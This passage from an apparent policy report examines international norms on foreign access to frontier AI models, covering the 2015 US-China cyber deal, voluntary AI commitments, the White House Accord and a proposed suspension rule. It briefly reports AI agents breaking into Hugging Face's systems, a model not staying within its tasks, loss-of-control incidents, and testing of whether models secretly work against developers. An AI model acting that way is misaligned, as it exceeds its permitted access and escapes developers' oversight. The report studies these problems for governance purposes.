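The United States had also put pressure on China. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against officials of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks. Shortly before Xi's visit, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use these sanctions against Chinese companies, and Obama told business leaders that he was planning measures to show China he was more than "mildly upset".

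### Did the hacking stop?

Nine months later, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to security executives and government advisers. The main evidence was *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins for its customers. FireEye had counted 262 successful intrusions from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of the intrusions, 182 affected American organisations.

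Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that FireEye found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Nearly half of the fall therefore came before the two presidents met. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one point in a change that had been under way for more than a year. It gave more weight to Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against officials who misused state resources, American pressure, and publicity about Chinese hacking since 2013. FireEye had an interest in this last explanation because it had produced some of that publicity itself.

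The same figures suggest that the agreement may have had some effect. Intrusions fell by about 43 per cent in the fifteen months to July 2015, and by almost 90 per cent in the ten months after that. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, which China may have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The threat of sanctions peaked in the same weeks, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the agreement.

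The figures for the latest months are probably also too low. Companies often discover a break-in months after it begins, so some intrusions from spring 2016 would not yet have been in the data. FireEye also saw only some of the intrusions, mostly those at its own customers.

Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three of them entered the networks of four companies connected with semiconductor production, although FireEye saw no data theft. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company and apparently prepared to copy them out. Either an airline supplier or an air force could use such software. Because the agreement banned theft only for commercial advantage, an investigator who found the stolen files would still have needed to know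 who received them to determine whether the theft violated it.

Some groups may have turned to other countries. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab saw a flurry of new spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. Much of this looked like political or military espionage, which the agreement with Washington did not cover.

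### The American accusations of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that China was still supporting the theft of trade secrets from American companies' networks. The office was building a case for tariffs, so it had a reason to look for violations. But in November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, also said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement and that its conduct had worsened over the previous year.

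In December, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign that reached more than 45 American technology companies. The charges linked them to China's Ministry of State Security, whereas the officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army. If the hacking had moved to a more careful agency, part of the decline FireEye measured may have occurred because fewer hackers were caught. China denied the accusations.

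Britain and Australia also publicly blamed China for the same campaign, and Australia cited the G20 leaders' 2015 commitment. The commitment was still somewhat useful after China had apparently broken it, because it gave these governments a standard that China had accepted. The apparent breach seems to have had few consequences for China beyond embarrassment, since the tariffs had several other causes.

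The evidence suggests that China reduced commercial hacking of American companies for about two years, mainly for its own reasons and to avoid sanctions. When the Trump administration began a broad trade dispute with China in 2018, China had less to gain from restraint because tariffs were coming anyway. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which a promise fails when breaches are hard to detect or the relationship is likely to worsen.

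Some promises between rivals about AI would be easier to monitor than others. Foreign customers can see within minutes that a model has been withdrawn, as they did in June 2026, so a promise to give notice would avoid the problem of detection. A promise not to steal model weights, which might come up in the two governments' current talks on AI, would have the same problem as the 2015 agreement. Negotiators could at least ban any unauthorised copying of weights, whatever its purpose, so that investigators would have to prove only who took the file. The two governments would probably find this harder to accept, because it would also bar their intelligence services from stealing a model for military use.

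## What do existing voluntary AI agreements say about access, and are they kept?

Governments and companies have accepted many voluntary agreements on AI since 2019, most of them about safety. Some call for wider access, but none of the main ones requires a supplier state or a developer to keep serving foreign users. Companies have a mixed record of keeping their safety promises. They have done worst at showing how they protect model weights, which a supplier state would want to know before allowing hosting abroad.

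### What the safety agreements say

Nearly 50 governments have accepted the OECD's AI Principles, which date from 2019 and were revised in 2024. The principles call on governments to encourage access to an AI "ecosystem", meaning data, computing power, networks and ways of sharing knowledge. A government could do this by giving its own universities time on a supercomputer, without letting any foreigner use its companies' models. The principles also call for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks undue harm. An official could cite that passage to defend a sudden withdrawal like the one in June 2026. The OECD collects information on what governments do but, unlike the Basel Committee, does not grade them.

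In the eleven points of its Hiroshima code of October 2023, the G7 asked developers to test advanced models, report what the models can and cannot do, and secure the weights, among other things. The code has no provision on the country where a developer should train a model or keep its weights. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code, in which developers answer a common set of questions and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The questions concern risk management, so a developer could answer all of them fully and still cut off a country's access to its models.

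Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They include American developers, the Chinese company Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Nothing in the commitments gives companies a reason to keep supplying a safe model.

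Under the Seoul text, companies should consider the results of outside testing by independent evaluators, their home governments (where they are headquartered) and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A foreign testing institute is therefore in a weak position with an American developer, because Washington can decide that the institute is not appropriate. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, the commitments gave Britain little to rely on.

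### Texts that call for wider access

About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration treats access mainly as a development problem, in which poorer countries lack computing power, data and skills. Participants also "took note" of a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledged it without necessarily agreeing to it. The declaration did not promise any country access to a particular model, so nobody could show that the American order four months later had broken it.

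The United Nations has a forum with much wider membership, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and planned a first session in Geneva in July 2026 and a second in May 2027. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains why many countries want such a forum. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres. Existing international initiatives on AI governance leave out 118 countries.

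However, governments use the Global Dialogue to exchange experience and discuss reports from a scientific panel, not to negotiate. They meet for two days a year, and the UN gave the forum no new money from its regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij want it to lead to a "roadmap" with annexes that governments would negotiate. One annex would cover shared computing power, regional centres and a voluntary fund. The annex could help a country run its own models, but would not protect its hospitals if they depended on a model hosted abroad.

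China has gone further in criticising restrictions. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its possible headquarters. These proposals are clearly aimed at American controls, and China has more to gain than to lose from the proposals while it needs foreign chips. They would constrain China more if other countries came to depend on closed Chinese models. China also has its own export and access restrictions.

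### Pax Silica

The United States founded Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and software. Eight countries attended the first summit in Washington, and all except the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands signed the founding declaration, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The signatories promised to provide stable supplies for the AI industry and to protect private investment from unfair practices such as dumping. According to VOA (2026), the State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

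India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said at the time that "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He probably meant China's control of minerals, but the phrase could also describe a country's reliance on American models.

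On 25 June, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica meeting (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The Commerce Department's order was still in force that day, and Fable 5 was offline everywhere. Pax Silica's members by then included Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but membership had not prevented cyber defenders in those countries from losing access to Mythos 5.

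In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries as members after that summit, plus the EU and Taiwan. He reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it better placed than other groups of its kind.

Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign a week later, according to Anews, citing the Financial Times.

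The declaration's preamble, as reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This is the closest any Pax Silica text comes to addressing foreign users, but a preamble only explains why the parties are acting. Most of the declaration is about keeping technology away from others. The signatories want to cooperate to enforce their "respective policies" against undue access to sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and VOA adds that they will work together against theft and smuggling.

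The United States released its new chip rule the next day, with a special licence requirement for shipments to Singapore, which had just signed the declaration. This did not break the declaration. If anything, Singapore had agreed to help enforce such policies.

Singapore may gain more from the five working groups that the signatories plan to set up. One would deal with "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". If a safe harbour means a country that faces looser export controls, the group could negotiate easier terms in return for better checks on customers. The other groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in important sectors, supply chains, and security.

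### The texts compared

None of these texts restricts where a developer may train a model or requires a government to notify foreign users before cutting off their access. The last column of the table lists other gaps that would matter to a country that depends on foreign models.

| Text | Accepted by | Closest clause on access | Reporting | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Nearly 50 governments | Encourage access to data, computing power and knowledge | The OECD collects information on national policies | Any duty towards users abroad |
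| Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments; 20 organisations reported in the first round | Secure model weights | Developers answer published questions | Conditions for hosting weights abroad |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Consider outside test results, including those of home governments | Companies publish safety frameworks | Access for foreign testing institutes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Spread AI resources more widely | None | Named suppliers, amounts or dates |
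| UN Global Dialogue, from 2026 | Open to all UN members | Exchange experience | Participants discuss a scientific panel's reports | Power to negotiate a text |
| China's proposals, 2023 and 2025 | Offered to all countries | Oppose disruption of the AI supply chain | None | Limits on China's own controls |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | The United States and nine partners | "Mutually beneficial access" (preamble) | None, though working groups will follow | Protection from members' own export controls |

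### What Washington and Beijing have announced

The United States and China have held their own talks on AI, mostly about accidents and misuse. Their accounts differ, and some of the best-known phrases come from the press or remarks to reporters.

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. On 26 September, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

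The Chinese readout was more general. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of the technology.

The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but that senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly. Shortly before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides would use it to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

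That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention guardrails. The United States had not published its own account by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

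The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from press reports, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but announced no content, date or procedure, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

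Bessent was more specific on television, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's remark about human control is consistent with this but does not mention the military. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations would count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

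The public record therefore shows a promised channel and further talks, but no agreed text on guardrails yet, and nothing about foreign customers' access to models. The American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing's account did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

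An incident channel could still help foreign users indirectly. Suppose a Chinese agency noticed that an American model had broken into a power company's network. If the agency could ask the US government whether this was an accident, both governments might limit their response to the system responsible. Without an answer, either might cut off a much wider group of users as a precaution.

### How companies kept their promises of 2023

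Access norms would depend on companies as well as governments, so it matters whether developers keep voluntary promises. The best evidence concerns the commitments they made to the Biden White House. Seven companies accepted these in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, helping users recognise AI-generated content and protecting unreleased model weights.

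Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke each promise down into criteria that an outsider could check, then searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

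These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would also get zero. Some secrecy is justified because detailed descriptions of security measures can help attackers. But a company could let an independent auditor inspect its security and publish only the result. Without an audit or similar check, neither the public nor a foreign government can tell which companies are careful about security.

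The scores also do not show how much the promises changed what the companies did. Several of the companies already tested their models before July 2023, and all had commercial reasons to keep unreleased weights from competitors, so some of the practices that earned points might have existed without the White House commitments.

The low score for weight security is a particular problem for hosting abroad. A government considering whether to let an American developer place its weights in Jakarta has to judge both the developer's safeguards and the data centre's. If the developer discloses nothing about its security at home, officials have no public standard to compare the Jakarta site with.

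### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because companies were to publish their safety frameworks by a set deadline, before the next major summit in Paris in February 2025. Later that year, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories were missing from its count. Companies that had not published a framework faced no penalty.

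It is harder to judge whether companies follow the frameworks. Google publicly released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it had kept them. The commitments require public transparency but do not say how soon after a release companies must publish a report, so each side could defend its reading.

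In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It changed this promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that stopping alone could leave the world less safe if less careful developers carried on.

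This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and staff, and the public still faces the risk from the others. Anthropic would have lost less by keeping the pledge if its rivals had been bound by the same rule. The company had also made the Seoul promise not to develop models with intolerable risks, but the Seoul text lets each company set its own limits, so a company can loosen its policy without clearly breaking the promise. Anthropic did at least publish the change, so customers and governments knew the old pledge no longer applied.

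Companies still sometimes hold back models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its next Astra model because the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks it was given. The decision matches what the company promised in Seoul, but OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and another such incident could have brought lawsuits and new regulation.

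### The White House Accord

The Trump administration made its own voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The agreement's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), though most reports call it the White House Accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

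Administration officials and the companies met on 3 December and set the first deadlines. CNA (2026) reports the following from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same day, it announces a process for introducing controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
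- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord more precise than it was in September. In January anyone will be able to ask whether Meta, for example, has hired an auditor. The quality of the audit will be harder to judge, especially if the companies choose and pay the auditors themselves. TRUSTe, the privacy certifier, had the same conflict of interest. The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others because a company that misses the date can say it aimed to meet it.

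In November, before there was a deadline, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators can receive source code, training data and unfinished models, and some will work inside the company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.

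OpenAI said this work supported its commitments under the accord. In the same week, California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control. OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to invite outside evaluators even without the accord. The agreements are still a real change, because evaluators with this much access can find problems that customers never see.

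The companies also have an unusual reason to keep these promises. They made the promises to a government that had shown in June that it could take a product off the market within hours. The accord sets no penalty for a developer that ignores it, but that developer might have more trouble the next time it needs the Commerce Department's goodwill. No foreign government has comparable influence over all six companies, so their conduct under the accord will be weak evidence of whether they would keep a similar promise to Indonesia.

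### Notice before a model disappears

The closest existing promises of continued access are in developers' customer terms. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so that customers can test a replacement. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of these models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep running them for customers. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for its older models.

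Customers can easily check whether a developer has given notice, and a developer that retired models without warning would probably lose business. Keeping the promise also costs little, since the company only has to run an old model for two more months. But the promise covers only the developer's own decisions, so it did not help Anthropic's customers when the government's order cut off their access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

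## What could an international norm on access say?

An access norm would need commitments from supplier states as well as companies, because developers can promise notice before they retire a model but not before a government orders a suspension. Those states will probably want something in return. The table lists eight candidate clauses.

| Clause | Who bears the main cost | How others would notice a breach | Closest earlier instrument |
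|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for each level of access | Supplier governments, which lose some freedom to favour applicants | A refusal does not fit the criteria | FATF criteria for listing countries |
| Give notice, reasons and a review before a suspension | Supplier governments, which have to wait | Users lose access without warning | WTO declaration on emergency food measures, 2022 |
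| Set an expiry date for emergency orders | Supplier governments | The order continues after that date | Withdrawal clause of the 1963 test ban treaty, which has no expiry date |
| Keep serving essential users | Developers, and supplier states that accept the remaining risk | A hospital or utility reports a cut-off | WTO exemption for food aid, 2022 |
| Protect weights hosted abroad | Data centres and developers | Auditors find a weakness, though a theft may stay hidden | Uranium bank in Kazakhstan |
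| Check the customers of large data centres | Data centres and their customers | Assessors examine a sample of records | FATF Recommendations |
| Share test results among public institutes | Institutes and developers | A partner institute receives nothing | Paris Memorandum on ship inspections |
| Report serious incidents | Developers, which risk lawsuits and embarrassment | Someone else discovers the incident | UN cyber norm on exchanging information |

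### Suspending access

An organisation that wants a restricted model often cannot find out what it must prove. RUSI wants governments and developers to agree on terms for different kinds of access, and to publish what triggers a review and what a "trusted" organisation has to show. Formal technical standards could follow, because standards bodies work slowly. Supplier states could still keep their tests for dangerous abilities secret. A water company, for example, might have to disclose its owners, name the employees who will use the model, and use it only on its own systems. If the company was refused despite meeting all three conditions, its government could ask which one it had failed.

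RUSI also applies principles from information security, such as giving each user only the access a task requires and ending it when the task is done. For example, an institute that spends a month testing a model's filters probably needs neither the weights nor a permanent account. RUSI asks whether the US government needs its thirty-day preview for a cyber review, or whether thirty days was just the period it could negotiate.

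Published criteria might help developers too. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and RUSI argues that a company in that position can hardly refuse a government request when it negotiates alone. The company could cite a shared standard when refusing, though this would not remove the pressure.

Criteria for admission do not settle how a government may withdraw access later. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, complained in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that no rules described how anyone could switch off such a model. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes some for the United States. Congress would create an independent review agency, which would match its response to the danger:

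- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer repairs the flaw and monitors use.
- If the model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer narrows access and keeps more detailed logs.
- If users can bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency restricts access temporarily and requires a fix.
- For an acute threat to national security, it issues an emergency order and begins a classified review.

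In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the reported flaw. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency gave a written decision within 30 days. Sceptics object that 72 hours is too short, since developers test their own models for months. Rasser replies that the agency would check only one claim, against results it already had from a pre-release review. This should work for a variant of a known jailbreak, but less well for a flaw unlike anything in the earlier tests.

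Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also proposes that decisions to block a model be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in November that the government could block models through a defined administrative process, according to a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). These proposals are about American procedure. An international clause could add a promise to notify the governments whose people would lose access.

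An emergency exception makes such a promise easier to keep. The G20's 2008 pledge had none, so a government that felt it had to restrict trade could only break the pledge. But an exception without limits would make the notice period worthless. If the US government could have renewed three-day emergency orders freely, six of them would have covered all 18 days of the June suspension. The clause therefore needs to cap the total length of an emergency restriction, and someone other than the official who issued the order should decide on any renewal.

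Some users need protection even during a justified suspension. When US authorities halted flights nationwide in late 2026, more than 3,500 planes already in the air landed safely over four hours, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. A developer could similarly refuse new customers immediately while hospitals and utilities kept their access or moved to another model. On 12 June Anthropic left all its other models running, so a hospital that used Fable 5 to summarise patient records could have switched fairly quickly if it had already tested one of them. Cyber defenders would have had more trouble, because an older model might miss the flaws that Mythos 5 could find.

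The list of essential users has to be short, or the supplier state could hardly suspend anything. Payment systems probably belong on it, but the Jakarta bank's loan checks could be delayed by a week.

The clause should also cover shortages of computing power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, partly because it worried that the company could not serve both the US government and more customers. In a shortage, a foreign hospital could lose service without any suspension order, much as COVAX lost vaccine deliveries in 2021.

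### What recipient states could offer

A supplier state that lets a developer host model weights in Jakarta takes a lasting risk, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. In return, it could require the data centre to encrypt the weights, limit access to a few named employees, log every attempt to copy files and admit an auditor whom both governments accept. Developers should meet the same standard at home, or recipients will suspect that the conditions are an excuse for refusing them access.

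War is another risk for a host. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026. The outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A host might therefore need a way to destroy the weights quickly and a second site that could take over serving its users.

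Recipient states could also check who rents advanced chips on their territory. They would have more reason to if the United States accepted their checks in place of an export licence, as Japan accepts privacy certificates in place of consent. Customers should be able to find out why a data centre refused them and correct mistakes. Otherwise, data centres may avoid whole countries, as some banks did after FATF listings.

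Public testing institutes could share their results with each other. Rasser proposes starting with mutual recognition of security evaluations, then agreeing on common test standards, and leaving common export controls for much later. The first two steps may have to happen together, because British officials can't easily rely on an American result without knowing how the Americans tested. He thinks most allied institutes lack the model access, computing power and security-cleared staff for frontier reviews. But by his figures CAISI, the American centre, has about 30 staff and spends roughly a tenth as much as its British counterpart, so the United States might gain a lot from British tests.

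Developers may resist wide sharing. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is also a regulator. A clause could limit the use of shared findings to safety work, so that a company would not be fined over a test it had volunteered for. The norm could also set a date by which a supplier state must let partner institutes begin their own tests. Britain could have cited such a date in September 2026.

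What an incident-reporting clause covers would depend largely on how it defines an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how an incident with a frontier model can fall outside the EU's reporting duty because it causes no physical damage. The European Commission has since stated in guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or its infrastructure also count. An international clause could avoid some of this trouble by listing reportable events, such as the theft of weights or a model's unauthorised entry into an outside computer system. The developer would inform its own government, which would then warn the countries affected. Germany and Singapore called for mandatory incident reporting at the UN in September, according to Regroup Playbook.

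### Where the published proposals disagree

Stauffacher wants binding rules only for extreme risks, such as loss of control over a model or its misuse for biological attacks. The rules would cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and with abilities well beyond those of earlier models. He compares this to bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. Shared test methods and formats for reporting incidents would be voluntary, and each country would decide everything else, including rules on deployment.

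He argues that most countries will reject binding rules unless the same deal gives them access to AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries feel that the suppliers did not deliver. For access to AI, he proposes help with adapting open models, shared regional computing centres and public money for open models. These would reduce dependence on American developers, but none would keep Fable 5 running in Jakarta. A government could even defend a suspension as one of the deployment choices that his scheme leaves to each state.

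MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) proposes making access depend on safety tests. A neutral body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would certify models from any country. For open-weight models, American law could require the companies that distribute them to check for a certificate. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) likewise suggests allowing the sale of any model that passes the tests. Such a norm would restrain governments that want to keep foreign models out. The June order was meant to keep an American model in the country, so the United States would also have to promise not to block exports of certified models.

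MacCarthy would begin with US-Chinese talks in which the two sides share information about risks and tests without expecting an agreement. Martin and Kelly are more ambitious. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that limits on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. Even with a well-verified limit on development, a foreign hospital would still not know how long it can use a model.

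Some proposals rely on the countries that receive AI systems to set conditions. The commentators Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to open their combined markets only to models that pass safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The same countries could require a notice period as a condition of sale. Their threat to refuse market access would be weak if their hospitals needed the model, and a developer could not honour the condition if Washington ordered otherwise. But American companies at risk of losing several large markets would have a strong reason to lobby for the notice period at home.

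### A suppliers' code, a club or an open declaration

A suppliers' code would need only the few governments that can withdraw a frontier model, so its members could quickly agree on notice periods and expiry dates. China may become a more relevant member, since MacCarthy reports that it is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. However, recipients would not be members, and the suppliers might focus on agreeing whom to refuse, as export-control groups do.

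Members of a club of trusted partners could trade commitments. Recipients would protect hosted weights and check customers, while suppliers would promise notice and continued service. Rasser suggests building on an existing network of ten governments that work on AI testing, and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. A club could share sensitive findings more safely than a large group. It could also expel a member whose data centres ignored the rules, though it could hardly do so to the United States, which would supply most of the models. If Indonesia was not admitted, the Jakarta bank would gain nothing and might find access harder to obtain.

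Any state could join an open declaration. Finland and Norway led one on human control of AI in September 2026, and Regroup Playbook reports that more than 30 countries support it. Texts with so many supporters tend to be vague, and a declaration without the United States would lack the government whose restraint matters most. But an open text can be precise if it is narrow, like the WTO's exemption for food aid.

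The clauses can take different forms. Clauses on hosting security and shared test results suit a club because they involve confidential inspections. Those on notice and protection for essential users suit an open declaration, since hospitals outside the club need them at least as much and suppliers would not have to reveal secrets.

### 12 June under a five-line norm

Suppose the United States had accepted this text before June 2026:

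1. A government that orders or asks a developer to suspend foreign access to a frontier model gives written reasons and 14 days' notice to the developer and to the governments of affected users.
2. In an emergency it may act without notice, but the suspension ends after 72 hours unless testers outside the responsible department confirm the danger in writing, and after 30 days in any case.
3. The suspension covers only the uses, users or countries that create the danger.
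4. Hospitals, utilities, payment systems and the people who defend their computers keep access to the model or to an adequate replacement.
5. The government publishes what the developer must do to end the suspension, and shares its testers' findings with the public testing institutes of participating states.

The table assumes that the Commerce Department would have used the emergency exception and tried to follow the rest. Times are US Eastern.

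| Time | What happened | Under the norm |
|---|---|---|
| About a day before the order | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak | Testers can already start to check the claim |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter without details of the danger | The letter describes the jailbreak, limits the suspension to Fable 5's work on software, and expires on Monday at 5:21 p.m. |
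| About 6:50 p.m. | Anthropic's time to comply runs out, by Spencer Fane's account | Anthropic blocks software work in Fable 5 for everyone, and cyber defenders keep Mythos 5 |
| Saturday, shortly after midnight | ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports the shutdown | Foreign governments have the reasons and the expiry date |
| Saturday and Sunday | Both models stay offline | Outside testers try the method on Fable 5 and on other models |
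| Monday 15 June, 5:21 p.m. | Both models are still offline, though Anthropic's staff have met officials that day | The suspension ends unless the testers have confirmed the danger |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the order | A confirmed suspension could continue until 12 July |

The letter arrived at 4:21 on Saturday morning in Jakarta. Under the norm, the bank could have kept checking loan documents with Fable 5, because the jailbreak involved software flaws. A programmer in Warsaw would have lost the model's help with code for at least the weekend. This assumes that Anthropic could have built a crude filter for software requests in 90 minutes. Otherwise, it would have had to switch Fable 5 off for most customers anyway and move the essential users to an older model.

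Lutnick would also have needed a legal way to impose the narrower limit, since export-control law gave him power only over foreign users. He could perhaps have licensed all foreign customers immediately, on condition that Anthropic blocked the method. Anthropic would then have had a good reason to block it for Americans too, because it could not tell them apart from foreign users.

Monday's result would have depended on the testers' conclusions. If they had found that other models could write the same code, as Anthropic later reported, the suspension would have ended after three days instead of 18. If they had thought the method might soon defeat all the safeguards, it could have lasted 30 days, 12 longer than it did. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider regulation by presidential pressure less transparent,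 accountable and stable than ordinary rules. In this case, however, informal negotiation brought the models back sooner than a 30-day limit would have.

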